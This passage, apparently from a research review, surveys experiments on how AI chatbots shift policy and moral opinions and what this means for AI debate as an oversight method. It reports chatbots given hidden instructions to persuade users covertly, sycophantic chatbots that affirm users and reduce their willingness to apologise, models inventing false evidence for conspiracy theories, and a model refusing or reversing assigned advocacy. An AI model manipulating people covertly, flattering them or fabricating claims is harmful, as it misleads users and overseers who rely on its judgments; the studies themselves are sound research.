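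Under these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had about as many turns as before, but it made about 12 checkable claims in each instead of 37. Participants' ratings are consistent with the restrictions mainly reducing the information the AI provided. Ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

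Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75 percent. However, the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and their restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Longer messages may persuade partly because they leave people less opportunity to think of objections. In the comparison of newer models, GPT-5 did worse when told to use facts, which is another reason to doubt that more claims always persuade better.

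Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up." A judge who hears only one side may do no better, and a one-sided experiment cannot measure how much an opposing debater would help. Debate rules also usually limit the length of statements, so that neither debater can win just by saying more.

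### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants agreed to sit through the arguments, and the researchers paid most of them. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and note that most experiments measure only acceptance. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is the harder part.

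Velez and colleagues tested both steps in the study that ended with their basic income conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and 632 of them also had the open persuasive conversation at the end.

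Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval roughly 0 to 0.069), about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On the yes-or-no version of the $1,500 question, the covert effect was 1 percentage point, and the data are compatible with no effect.

The covert arguments reached few people because users seldom discussed anything related to basic income. The researchers chose the topic partly because it connects with jobs and money, but only 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5 percent about everyday money and work. Other political topics would have given even fewer openings, with immigration at 0.3 percent and abortion at 0.04 percent. The instructions also told the chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, because pushing harder would have risked revealing the attempt to persuade.

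The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups, which brought the figure to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, their average effect was

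$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

or 0.068 before rounding. That is twice the original estimate but still less than a fifth of 0.36. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings did receive more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few, yet they were no more persuaded.

The covert arguments were also short. The sentences mentioning basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open version. Many people had seen the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert version's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, but the researchers defined this group afterwards and do not treat the result as causal.

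Some users noticed the covert version anyway. They rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary version, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried to persuade people more forcefully might lose customers.

Judging a debate is much closer to the open conversation. The judge has to read the arguments, which stay on one topic, and gives a verdict right after. The judge also knows that both debaters want to win, but knowing this may do little to prevent persuasion. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, and it still moved their opinions. In a debate, the two sides' arguments may partly cancel out, so these one-sided effects don't predict how far a judge will move.

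### How long the effects last

Most of the studies measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. A few asked again weeks or months later:

| Study | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British political issues | 1 month | about 10 points out of 100 | about 4 | 36–42% |
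| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.363 points on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | 5–10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 | 14% |

The social media result comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. They had planned a second survey on basic income four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. They therefore did not measure how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

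The table suggests that roughly half the effect survives the first month and little remains by the end of a year, but it does not show a single rate of decline because the studies used different issues, models and participants. The longest follow-up, which the researchers had not preregistered, took place in September 2026 with 2,782 people. The interval for the AI's remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

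Effects that last for months are hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers. Their decline still matters for debate, because a judge normally gives a verdict right after the debate, and training on that verdict would reward short-lived changes of opinion as much as lasting ones. Experimenters could ask judges for a second verdict a month later. They would also need to ask any judge who had gone back to her starting opinion why she did so, because she might have thought of a good objection or just forgotten the arguments.

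## Measuring how AI advice moves moral judgments

In the policy experiments, the most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most checkable claims. A moral dilemma leaves less room for that kind of persuasion because its description already supplies most of the facts. Researchers who study moral persuasion also measure different outcomes from those in the policy experiments. Some ask participants to judge one case, such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Others combine answers to many cases to measure whether someone generally leans toward deontology (following rules that forbid certain acts whatever the results) or utilitarianism (doing whatever produces the best results overall).

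### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant in an online experiment one of the six.

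The participants, all US residents, then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

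In the bridge version, 63 percent of participants who read ChatGPT's advice to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25 percent of those who read its advice not to. When the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch version, whichever source the researchers named.

Asked afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67 percent thought the others would have. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, if they could discount the advice, their guesses about what they would have said without it should match across the groups. The guesses still differed in the direction of the advice.

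The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later name both the advisor and the advice. They had preregistered this rule, but people who rejected the advice may have been more likely to misremember it, which would inflate the effect. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the gap between 63 and 25 percent doesn't show which advice changed people's judgments.

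Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included a no-advice group in an experiment in Japan. Of the 111 people in that group, 50.5 percent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. Advice written by GPT-4 changed judgments in the switch version but had no detectable effect in the bridge version, where the American experiment had found that advice could reverse the majority judgment. Ikeda suggests that advice has less effect on judgments based on strong negative emotions. That doesn't explain the American result, and the two experiments also differed in language, population and the wording of the advice.

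ChatGPT's advice on the two most famous moral dilemmas has become more utilitarian from one version to the next since 2022, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025).

### Verdicts without arguments

The reasons ChatGPT gave for its advice might have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with 1,269 participants, using the bridge version. Some read ChatGPT's full answer, and others read only the sentence with its recommendation. The table gives the percentage who thought pushing the stranger was right.

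| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. The researchers think people find dilemmas uncomfortable, accept any way out, and justify the choice to themselves afterwards.

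If people's judgments move after they see a model's argument, the experiment may be measuring only the influence of the argument's conclusion. This is a bigger problem in a consultancy than in a debate, where the judge hears both conclusions.

Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). Russian participants judged 18 dilemmas after hearing answers they believed came from an AI. The answers were actually recordings in a synthetic voice, and on 12 of the dilemmas they went against what most people say. Participants who also heard a sentence or two of justification moved 0.80 standard deviations closer to these unpopular answers than participants who heard only the answers. They moved about as close as another group did when six actors on a video call all gave the unpopular answer.

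Repetition may explain why the two results differ. People can take one surprising verdict as guidance, but a dozen without reasons may make them think the adviser is faulty. Some participants who heard only answers told interviewers that the AI was not yet fully trained.

Venerina and colleagues also had participants write down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the supposed AI, fewer than 3 percent did, so the people who sided with it were probably not just being polite.

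### A rule-based model and a consequence-based model

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations could change a person's general moral leaning. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences, and had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of them.

All 20 dilemmas involve harming someone. In ten, the harm produces a greater benefit, so rules and consequences point in opposite directions. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both point toward rejecting it. The scoring method, called process dissociation, assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability $U$ and otherwise applies the rule against harm with probability $D$. The chances of rejecting the harm are then

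$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{small benefit}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{large benefit}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the rejection rate in large-benefit dilemmas from the rate in small-benefit ones gives $U$, and dividing the large-benefit rate by $1-U$ gives $D$. Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten small-benefit dilemmas and five of the ten large-benefit ones. Then $U = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and $D = 0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. A person who becomes more willing to sacrifice one life for five may have come to care more about consequences or less about the rule against killing. These scores can distinguish the two changes, unlike a single trolley question. $D$ is undefined only for someone who always decides by consequences, because $1-U$ is then zero. The researchers removed five such people across two experiments.

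In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The differences between the two groups, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| | Right after each discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward rules, higher with the rule-based chatbot | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Leaning toward consequences, higher with the consequence-based chatbot | 0.98 | 0.73 |

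About 59 percent of the first difference and 74 percent of the second remained after two weeks. But participants gave each immediate judgment just after discussing that dilemma, so the first column partly measures how often they accepted a chatbot's answer. The later survey used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

The second experiment had 274 American participants and added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot leaned 0.77 standard deviations more toward rules and 0.75 less toward consequences. People who talked with the consequence-based chatbot leaned 0.67 standard deviations more toward consequences, but the chatbot had no clear effect on how much they leaned toward rules.

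All three groups then rated 11 policy proposals from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The proposals included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and permission to torture terrorists during interrogation. The chatbots had discussed only the dilemmas, so these ratings are a better test of a general change than the dilemma scores.

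Lyu and colleagues estimated what they call indirect effects:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is how much a chatbot changed a person's moral leaning, and $b$ is how strongly that leaning is associated with the policy rating among people in the same group. For the rule-based chatbot, the indirect effect was negative and distinguishable from zero for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for voting intentions on all 11. These effects ranged in size from about 0.2 to 0.5 points, with the largest for abortion. The consequence-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

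This is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so $a$ is a causal effect, but $b$ is only a correlation. Religious participants, for example, might both lean toward rules and oppose abortion. The indirect effect can then be clearly negative even if the chatbot changed nobody's opinion on abortion. A difference between the groups' average policy ratings would be stronger evidence.

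The direction of the results is also odd, since the rule-based chatbot was linked to lower support for gun restrictions, torture, legal abortion and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues think that people who lean toward rules see voting for a new policy as an act that might violate a value, and keeping the old policy as safer. But every proposal was worded as a new policy, so the experiment can't separate this caution from a general tendency to disagree. The researchers also didn't ask about the policies again later, so the experiment doesn't show whether any carry-over lasted.

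### Everyday wrongs and personal conflicts

Trolley problems are unusual, so researchers have also tested more ordinary moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

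Average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later the averages were 6.81 and 4.67, so the changes had not faded. Ratings barely changed in the control scenarios, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, so the shift in ratings could reflect drift rather than persuasion. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move toward the average when people rate again, even if nobody has argued with them. The flat average in the control scenarios doesn't rule out drift, because those scenarios mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do rule it out, but their sample is small, and only 26 people with follow-up data had heard arguments for strictness.

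*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots affect people's judgments of their own behavior. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done, as many commercial models do, or did not. Those who talked with the affirming version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

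The participants also trusted the affirming version more and rated its answers as better, so training on their ratings would favour it.

### Moral views compared with policy views

Moral views might seem harder to change than opinions on policy, since they are closer to a person's sense of who they are. The experiments do not bear this out. Dividing each effect by the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating puts the results on a rough common scale:

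| Study | What people rated | Effect as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Basic income | 12% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | about 10% |
| Teng and colleagues | Everyday wrongs, toward leniency | 6% |
| Teng and colleagues | Everyday wrongs, toward strictness | 16% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right in a conflict | 17% |

Some of the moral effects are larger than the policy effects and some are smaller, but the studies are too different to support a ranking. The figure for personal conflicts measures the difference between two influences, an affirming chatbot and one that pushed back, whereas the policy studies compared a persuader with a neutral conversation. The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of their paper that they asked for ambiguous conflicts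 because these leave room for beliefs to change.

A fair comparison would use the same model, participants and rating scale to test persuasion on a policy and on a moral dilemma, with a control conversation for each. Lyu and colleagues come closest, since they measured both kinds of opinion in the same people, but their chatbots argued only about the dilemmas.

### How deep the changes go

People may easily change their answers to moral dilemmas because most have never thought about a case like pushing a stranger off a bridge and have no earlier position to defend. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people in Japan judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem and then read an argument by ChatGPT against their own answer. 32 percent reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37 percent in the bridge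 version. People who had been less confident at the start were more likely to reverse, while general trust in AI made no difference. The experiment had no control group.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested how 62 American military cadets responded to opposing moral advice from a robot or human assistant they had worked with for three months. The cadets first chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The assistant then recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the assistant next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original answers. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. All the cadets heard the recommendations in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the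 two recommendations cancelled out or the cadets just followed the latest advice.

However, the effects in Hong Kong and in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment lasted at least two weeks, as did several of the policy effects. People also changed their judgments of ordinary wrongs and of their own quarrels, where they presumably already had views.

The lasting changes in answers are limited evidence that values changed, because both two-week surveys repeated questions that participants had already discussed with a chatbot. The Hong Kong participants who came to see an act as less wrong did not consistently want to punish it less, though one might expect them to if their values had shifted. Researchers could better test for changed values by asking at the follow-up about dilemmas that participants had not discussed with a chatbot.

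## Testing whether a model persuades equally well for either side

The two debaters in an AI debate are usually copies of one model. If that model argues well for a basic income but hedges and changes the subject when arguing against one, the copy defending basic income will win more often than its case deserves. Having the copies trade sides doesn't help, because both have the same weakness. Without a known correct answer, the experimenter can't tell whether one side keeps winning because of this weakness or because it has the better case.

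Researchers can look for this problem by having a model argue each side to different groups of people. The side difference is the gap between the two persuasive effects. If higher scores mean opinions closer to side A, it is

$$D = (\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_C) - (\bar{y}_C - \bar{y}_B) = \bar{y}_A + \bar{y}_B - 2\bar{y}_C$$

where $\bar{y}_A$ and $\bar{y}_B$ are the average opinions of people who heard arguments for A and for B, and $\bar{y}_C$ is the control group's average. If these are 58, 47 and 50, the model moved people 8 points toward A and 3 points toward B, so the side difference is 5 points.

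Without the control group, the researchers would know only that the two groups ended up 11 points apart, which is the sum of the two effects. That sum could be the same even if the model were equally persuasive for both sides. The control average counts twice in the formula, so a one-point error in it changes the side difference by two points.

A side difference can come from four places, and they have different consequences for a debate:

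| Source | Example with basic income | Consequence for a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger arguments for one side | The evidence about costs favours opponents | The better case wins, as it should |
| The model's leaning or reluctance | The model hedges when it argues against the policy | The debate is tilted for reasons unrelated to merit |
| An audience with more room to move one way | Most participants start out strongly in favour | Depends on the judge's own starting opinion |
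| Unequal delivery | The chatbot brings up arguments for one side more often | Rules on turns and length mostly prevent it |

### Steering models left and right

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) chose at random which side a model would argue. Their 1,523 American participants gave opinions on four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving each opinion, a participant either discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes or had no conversation. Some models were instructed to argue the conservative or the liberal side, some were not instructed to take a side, and one presented both sides.

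The researchers report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the event is choosing the conservative side, and the comparison group had either a balanced conversation or none. The odds ratio was 2.16 for models steered conservative and 0.65 for models steered liberal. The ratio below 1 means that people moved toward the liberal side, so both kinds of model moved people in the direction they were steered.

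An odds ratio of 2.16 raises a 50 percent chance of choosing the conservative side to 68 percent, and an odds ratio of 0.65 lowers it to 39 percent.

The distances from 1 are misleading as a measure of strength, because doubling the odds and halving them are equally large changes, but 2 is further from 1 than 0.5 is. Logarithms correct this:

$$\ln 2.16 \approx 0.77, \qquad \ln 0.65 \approx -0.43$$

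On this scale, conservative steering had an effect of 0.77 and liberal steering an effect of 0.43, a difference of 0.34. Both estimates depend on the same comparison group, so they are not independent. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 0.7 for the difference, which could therefore be due to chance.

The result could also reflect which models argued each side. For every topic, Aldahoul and colleagues picked conservative-leaning models for the conservative side and liberal-leaning models for the liberal side. On gun control, for instance, the conservative side included Grok 4.3 and the liberal side included GPT-4o. In a debate between copies of one model, the same model argues both sides.

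The researchers had measured these leanings by giving 43 models the questions from a large American election survey and comparing each model's position on each issue with voters' positions. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. In three model families, they also compared versions from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The later versions were all further left, close to strong Democrats.

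The estimated effect of conservative steering was larger than that of liberal steering, whereas the reverse would probably be true if such leanings made models better advocates. The leanings also had no detectable effect by themselves. When models discussed a proposal without instructions to take a side, people who talked with conservative-leaning models were no more likely to choose the conservative side than people who talked with liberal-leaning ones (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.82 to 1.17). A model's answers to a political questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to which side it argues better.

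### A spoken conversation about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had one model argue both sides of a question. They asked 616 people in Britain how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to hold one position, hold the other, or receive no instruction about which to take. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

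Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one, a difference of 0.58 points. When the model had no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough."

These three numbers fit a pattern in which every conversation has a shift of about 0.3 points toward "not far enough", and assigning a position adds a shift of about 0.7 points toward that position. Compared with conversations with no assigned position, the instruction to argue "too far" made a larger difference (0.75 points) than the instruction to argue "not far enough" (0.59 points). The model could follow either instruction, but the 0.3-point shift partly offset the effect of arguing "too far".

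Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify what GPT-4o did in each conversation. On a test sample, Gemini's classifications agreed with a human coder's about 92 percent of the time.

| Share of conversations in which GPT-4o | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence or examples | 98% | 88% |
| Engaged with the participant's stated reasons | 85% | 52% |
| Engaged with them when the participant disagreed | 83% | 25% |

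When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it also hedged in 89 percent of conversations and changed the subject in 55 percent, well above the rates in the other two conditions. Participants still rated the conversations as about equally persuasive across the three conditions. Asking judges whether both debaters argued well might therefore fail to reveal this kind of bias.

Frantzi and colleagues think the model's training made one position easier for it to argue, but they acknowledge that there may just be fewer good arguments for "too far". The transcripts would look much the same either way, since a debater with few good arguments would also hedge and change the subject. The instructions add to the uncertainty because they told the model to hold its position only if it was tenable, which allowed it to retreat.

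### When the audience's opinions decide the direction

In other experiments, researchers had chatbots argue against whatever each participant already believed, so the two sides' arguments reached different people. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, opponents of a higher minimum wage or of in-state tuition for illegal immigrants heard arguments for the policy, and supporters heard arguments against it. The effects, averaged over both issues, were as follows in percentage points:

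| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

All four models were much more persuasive when they argued for the policy. The researchers list several possible reasons: the models may argue better for Democratic positions, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, the survey company's volunteers may be unusual, or the result may apply only to these two issues. On both issues, the liberal position was also the one in favour of change, so the experiment can't distinguish an advantage for liberal arguments from an advantage for arguments for change.

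The researchers assigned the models at random, so all four faced similar participants. This makes the differences between the models more informative than the gap they all showed between arguing for the policy and arguing against it. Claude had the largest gap, but possibly only because it was the most persuasive model overall. Claude, Gemini and Grok were each a little over twice as persuasive for the policy as against it, and GPT-5 was about 1.8 times as persuasive. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether GPT-5 was really more even-handed.

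The basic income experiment gave the opposite result, though basic income is also usually considered a left-wing policy. In the open conversation, Velez and colleagues found that arguments against basic income moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations, while arguments for it moved opponents by 0.22. A general advantage for liberal arguments would have produced the reverse. Supporters of basic income may hold their views less firmly than supporters of a higher minimum wage, or there may be better arguments against basic income. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because only people who started out neutral, about 7 percent of the sample, heard a randomly chosen side.

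When the chatbot argued covertly over eight weeks, the order was reversed:

| | Arguing for basic income, to opponents | Arguing against it, to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.057 | 0.022 |

This is probably partly because the chatbot didn't argue both sides in the same way. Participants whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it. Velez and colleagues explain that the case for basic income was easier to work into a conversation about something else. Someone worried about losing a job might welcome a suggestion that could help, but to argue against basic income, the chatbot first has to bring up a policy the person hadn't mentioned. The chatbot also often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before criticizing it,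 but usually argued for it without mentioning drawbacks.

The researchers had tried to prevent this imbalance. With their first draft of the instructions, the model mentioned basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when it favoured the policy and 2 of 40 when it opposed it. They then used an automated method to rewrite the instructions until the two versions performed more evenly, and in a further test the rates were 30 and 23 percent. The two versions differed only in the words that set the side, but in the first week of actual use, 29 percent of participants had encountered basic income if their chatbot favoured it, compared with 16 percent if it opposed it.

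The covert effects are also very small. The gap of 0.035 between them is about as large as its standard error, so the reversed order may be due to chance.

People's suspicions that a model is biased can also make it more persuasive for one side than the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue for economists' consensus view to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with it. They warned some participants that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and the warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. If conservatives already expect chatbots to be liberal, a model could persuade them less even if its arguments for both sides were equally good.

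### Elections and inaccurate claims

Elections are a convenient test because the two sides are easy to define. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chatbots that supported one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations supporting her, and the share intending to vote for Donald Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations supporting him. The intervals around these estimates overlap considerably.

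In the Canadian results, the model's average effect was nearly the same for both party leaders. Conversations supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid them, an average of about 4.8. Conversations supporting the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, raised his share by 5.0 points. Carney's figure includes both kinds of conversation, so comparing it with Poilievre's 7.2 alone would make the model seem more persuasive for the right.

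In all three countries, however, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-wing candidate. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who attribute the problem to "imbalances in what the models ‘know’" and note that it occurred despite instructions to be truthful. Lin and colleagues' result could mean that the models had learned fewer accurate arguments for right-wing candidates, or that these candidates' positions are harder to defend accurately.

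Participants are bad at noticing false claims, so a persuasion experiment can miss that a model relies on more of them when arguing for one side. Two copies of a model that argue opposite sides equally persuasively in separate conversations could still have unequal chances in a debate, where each can point out the other's errors. The copy that relies on more false claims would be at a disadvantage if the judge can check them, but might not be otherwise.

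Persuasion also depends on which side the audience starts on, though experiments disagree about how. In their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai report that the American effects on candidate preference were strongest when the model supported a candidate the participant had initially opposed. In the policy experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people instead moved less when the model argued against their own party. The conflict may come from how the experiments measured opinion. Lin and colleagues used a 100-point scale, which can capture a small move toward the other candidate. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only support or opposition, so someone far from switching sides could move without changing their answer. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no such difference between the parties and want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

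### Conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong

Researchers can use conspiracy theories to test whether a model's greater success in arguing one side has anything to do with that side's merit. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants chose the theories, such as the claim that the American government was behind the September 11 attacks, and the researchers randomly assigned the model's side. Random assignment made the two groups similar, and both started near the middle of the scale, with about as much room to move up as down.

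If better arguments persuade better, the models should have been much more effective against the theories. They were not, as these changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 show:

| Model | Increase when arguing for the theory | Decrease when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
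| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group, so a general drift in people's answers would add to one column and subtract from the other. Even so, they are evidence against judging a position's merit by how persuasively a model can argue for it. A side difference near zero doesn't mean that two positions are equally well supported.

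Arguing for the truth produced large shifts more often, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

The last three models in the table took part in the same experiment, and the researchers randomly assigned both the model and the side. Claude was 6.1 points more effective for the theories than against them, while Gemini was 9.2 points more effective against them. These two side differences are about 15 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 6 to 25 points, though Costello and colleagues describe the differences between the models as fairly small. Because assignment was random and both models could draw on the same arguments, neither different audiences nor the strength of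 the available arguments can explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a side difference can come from the model itself.

The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence, and 89 percent of Gemini's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 41 percent of Claude's. Gemini was still less effective than Claude at promoting the theories, so dishonesty doesn't account for the difference.

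GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21 percent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. If two copies of GPT-5.2 debated such a theory, one side might go undefended. That could be harmless on a factual question, because the undefended side is usually wrong, but on a moral question the judge would hear a case only for the side that the developer's training had led the model to favor.

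An instruction to use only accurate information had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-4o. The model refused or failed to promote the theory in 14.8 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. In the rest, it was 64 percent as effective as the standard version, which works out to about 7.6 points. The average effect was then roughly

$$0.852 \times 7.6 - 0.148 \times 14.4 \approx 4.3$$

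compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. Refusals explain part of the drop, but the model would have lost more than a third of its effect even if it had always complied. Its arguments against the theories lost none of their force. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model was willing to argue either side, it was 3.1 points more effective against the theories than for them (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

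Demanding accuracy from the model gave the better-supported side a modest advantage. The model could still mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts next to each other. Fact-checking each claim in a debate would not catch this, but an opponent who knows the missing context might.

The difference between sides also depends on which outcome is measured. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, the effect on what people would post was about three times as large when the model argued against a theory as when it argued for it, even though beliefs moved by similar amounts. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. A judge who has to defend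 a verdict to others might therefore be harder to mislead than one who only fills in a rating, although nobody has tested this in a debate.

### Isolating the model's own tilt

An experiment on a contested policy would need to assign the side at random to everyone, whatever they believed beforehand, and have the same model argue both sides. Limits on the number and length of messages would equalize delivery. The side difference for model $m$ on issue $j$ would then have two parts:

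$$D_{mj} = s_j + t_{mj}$$

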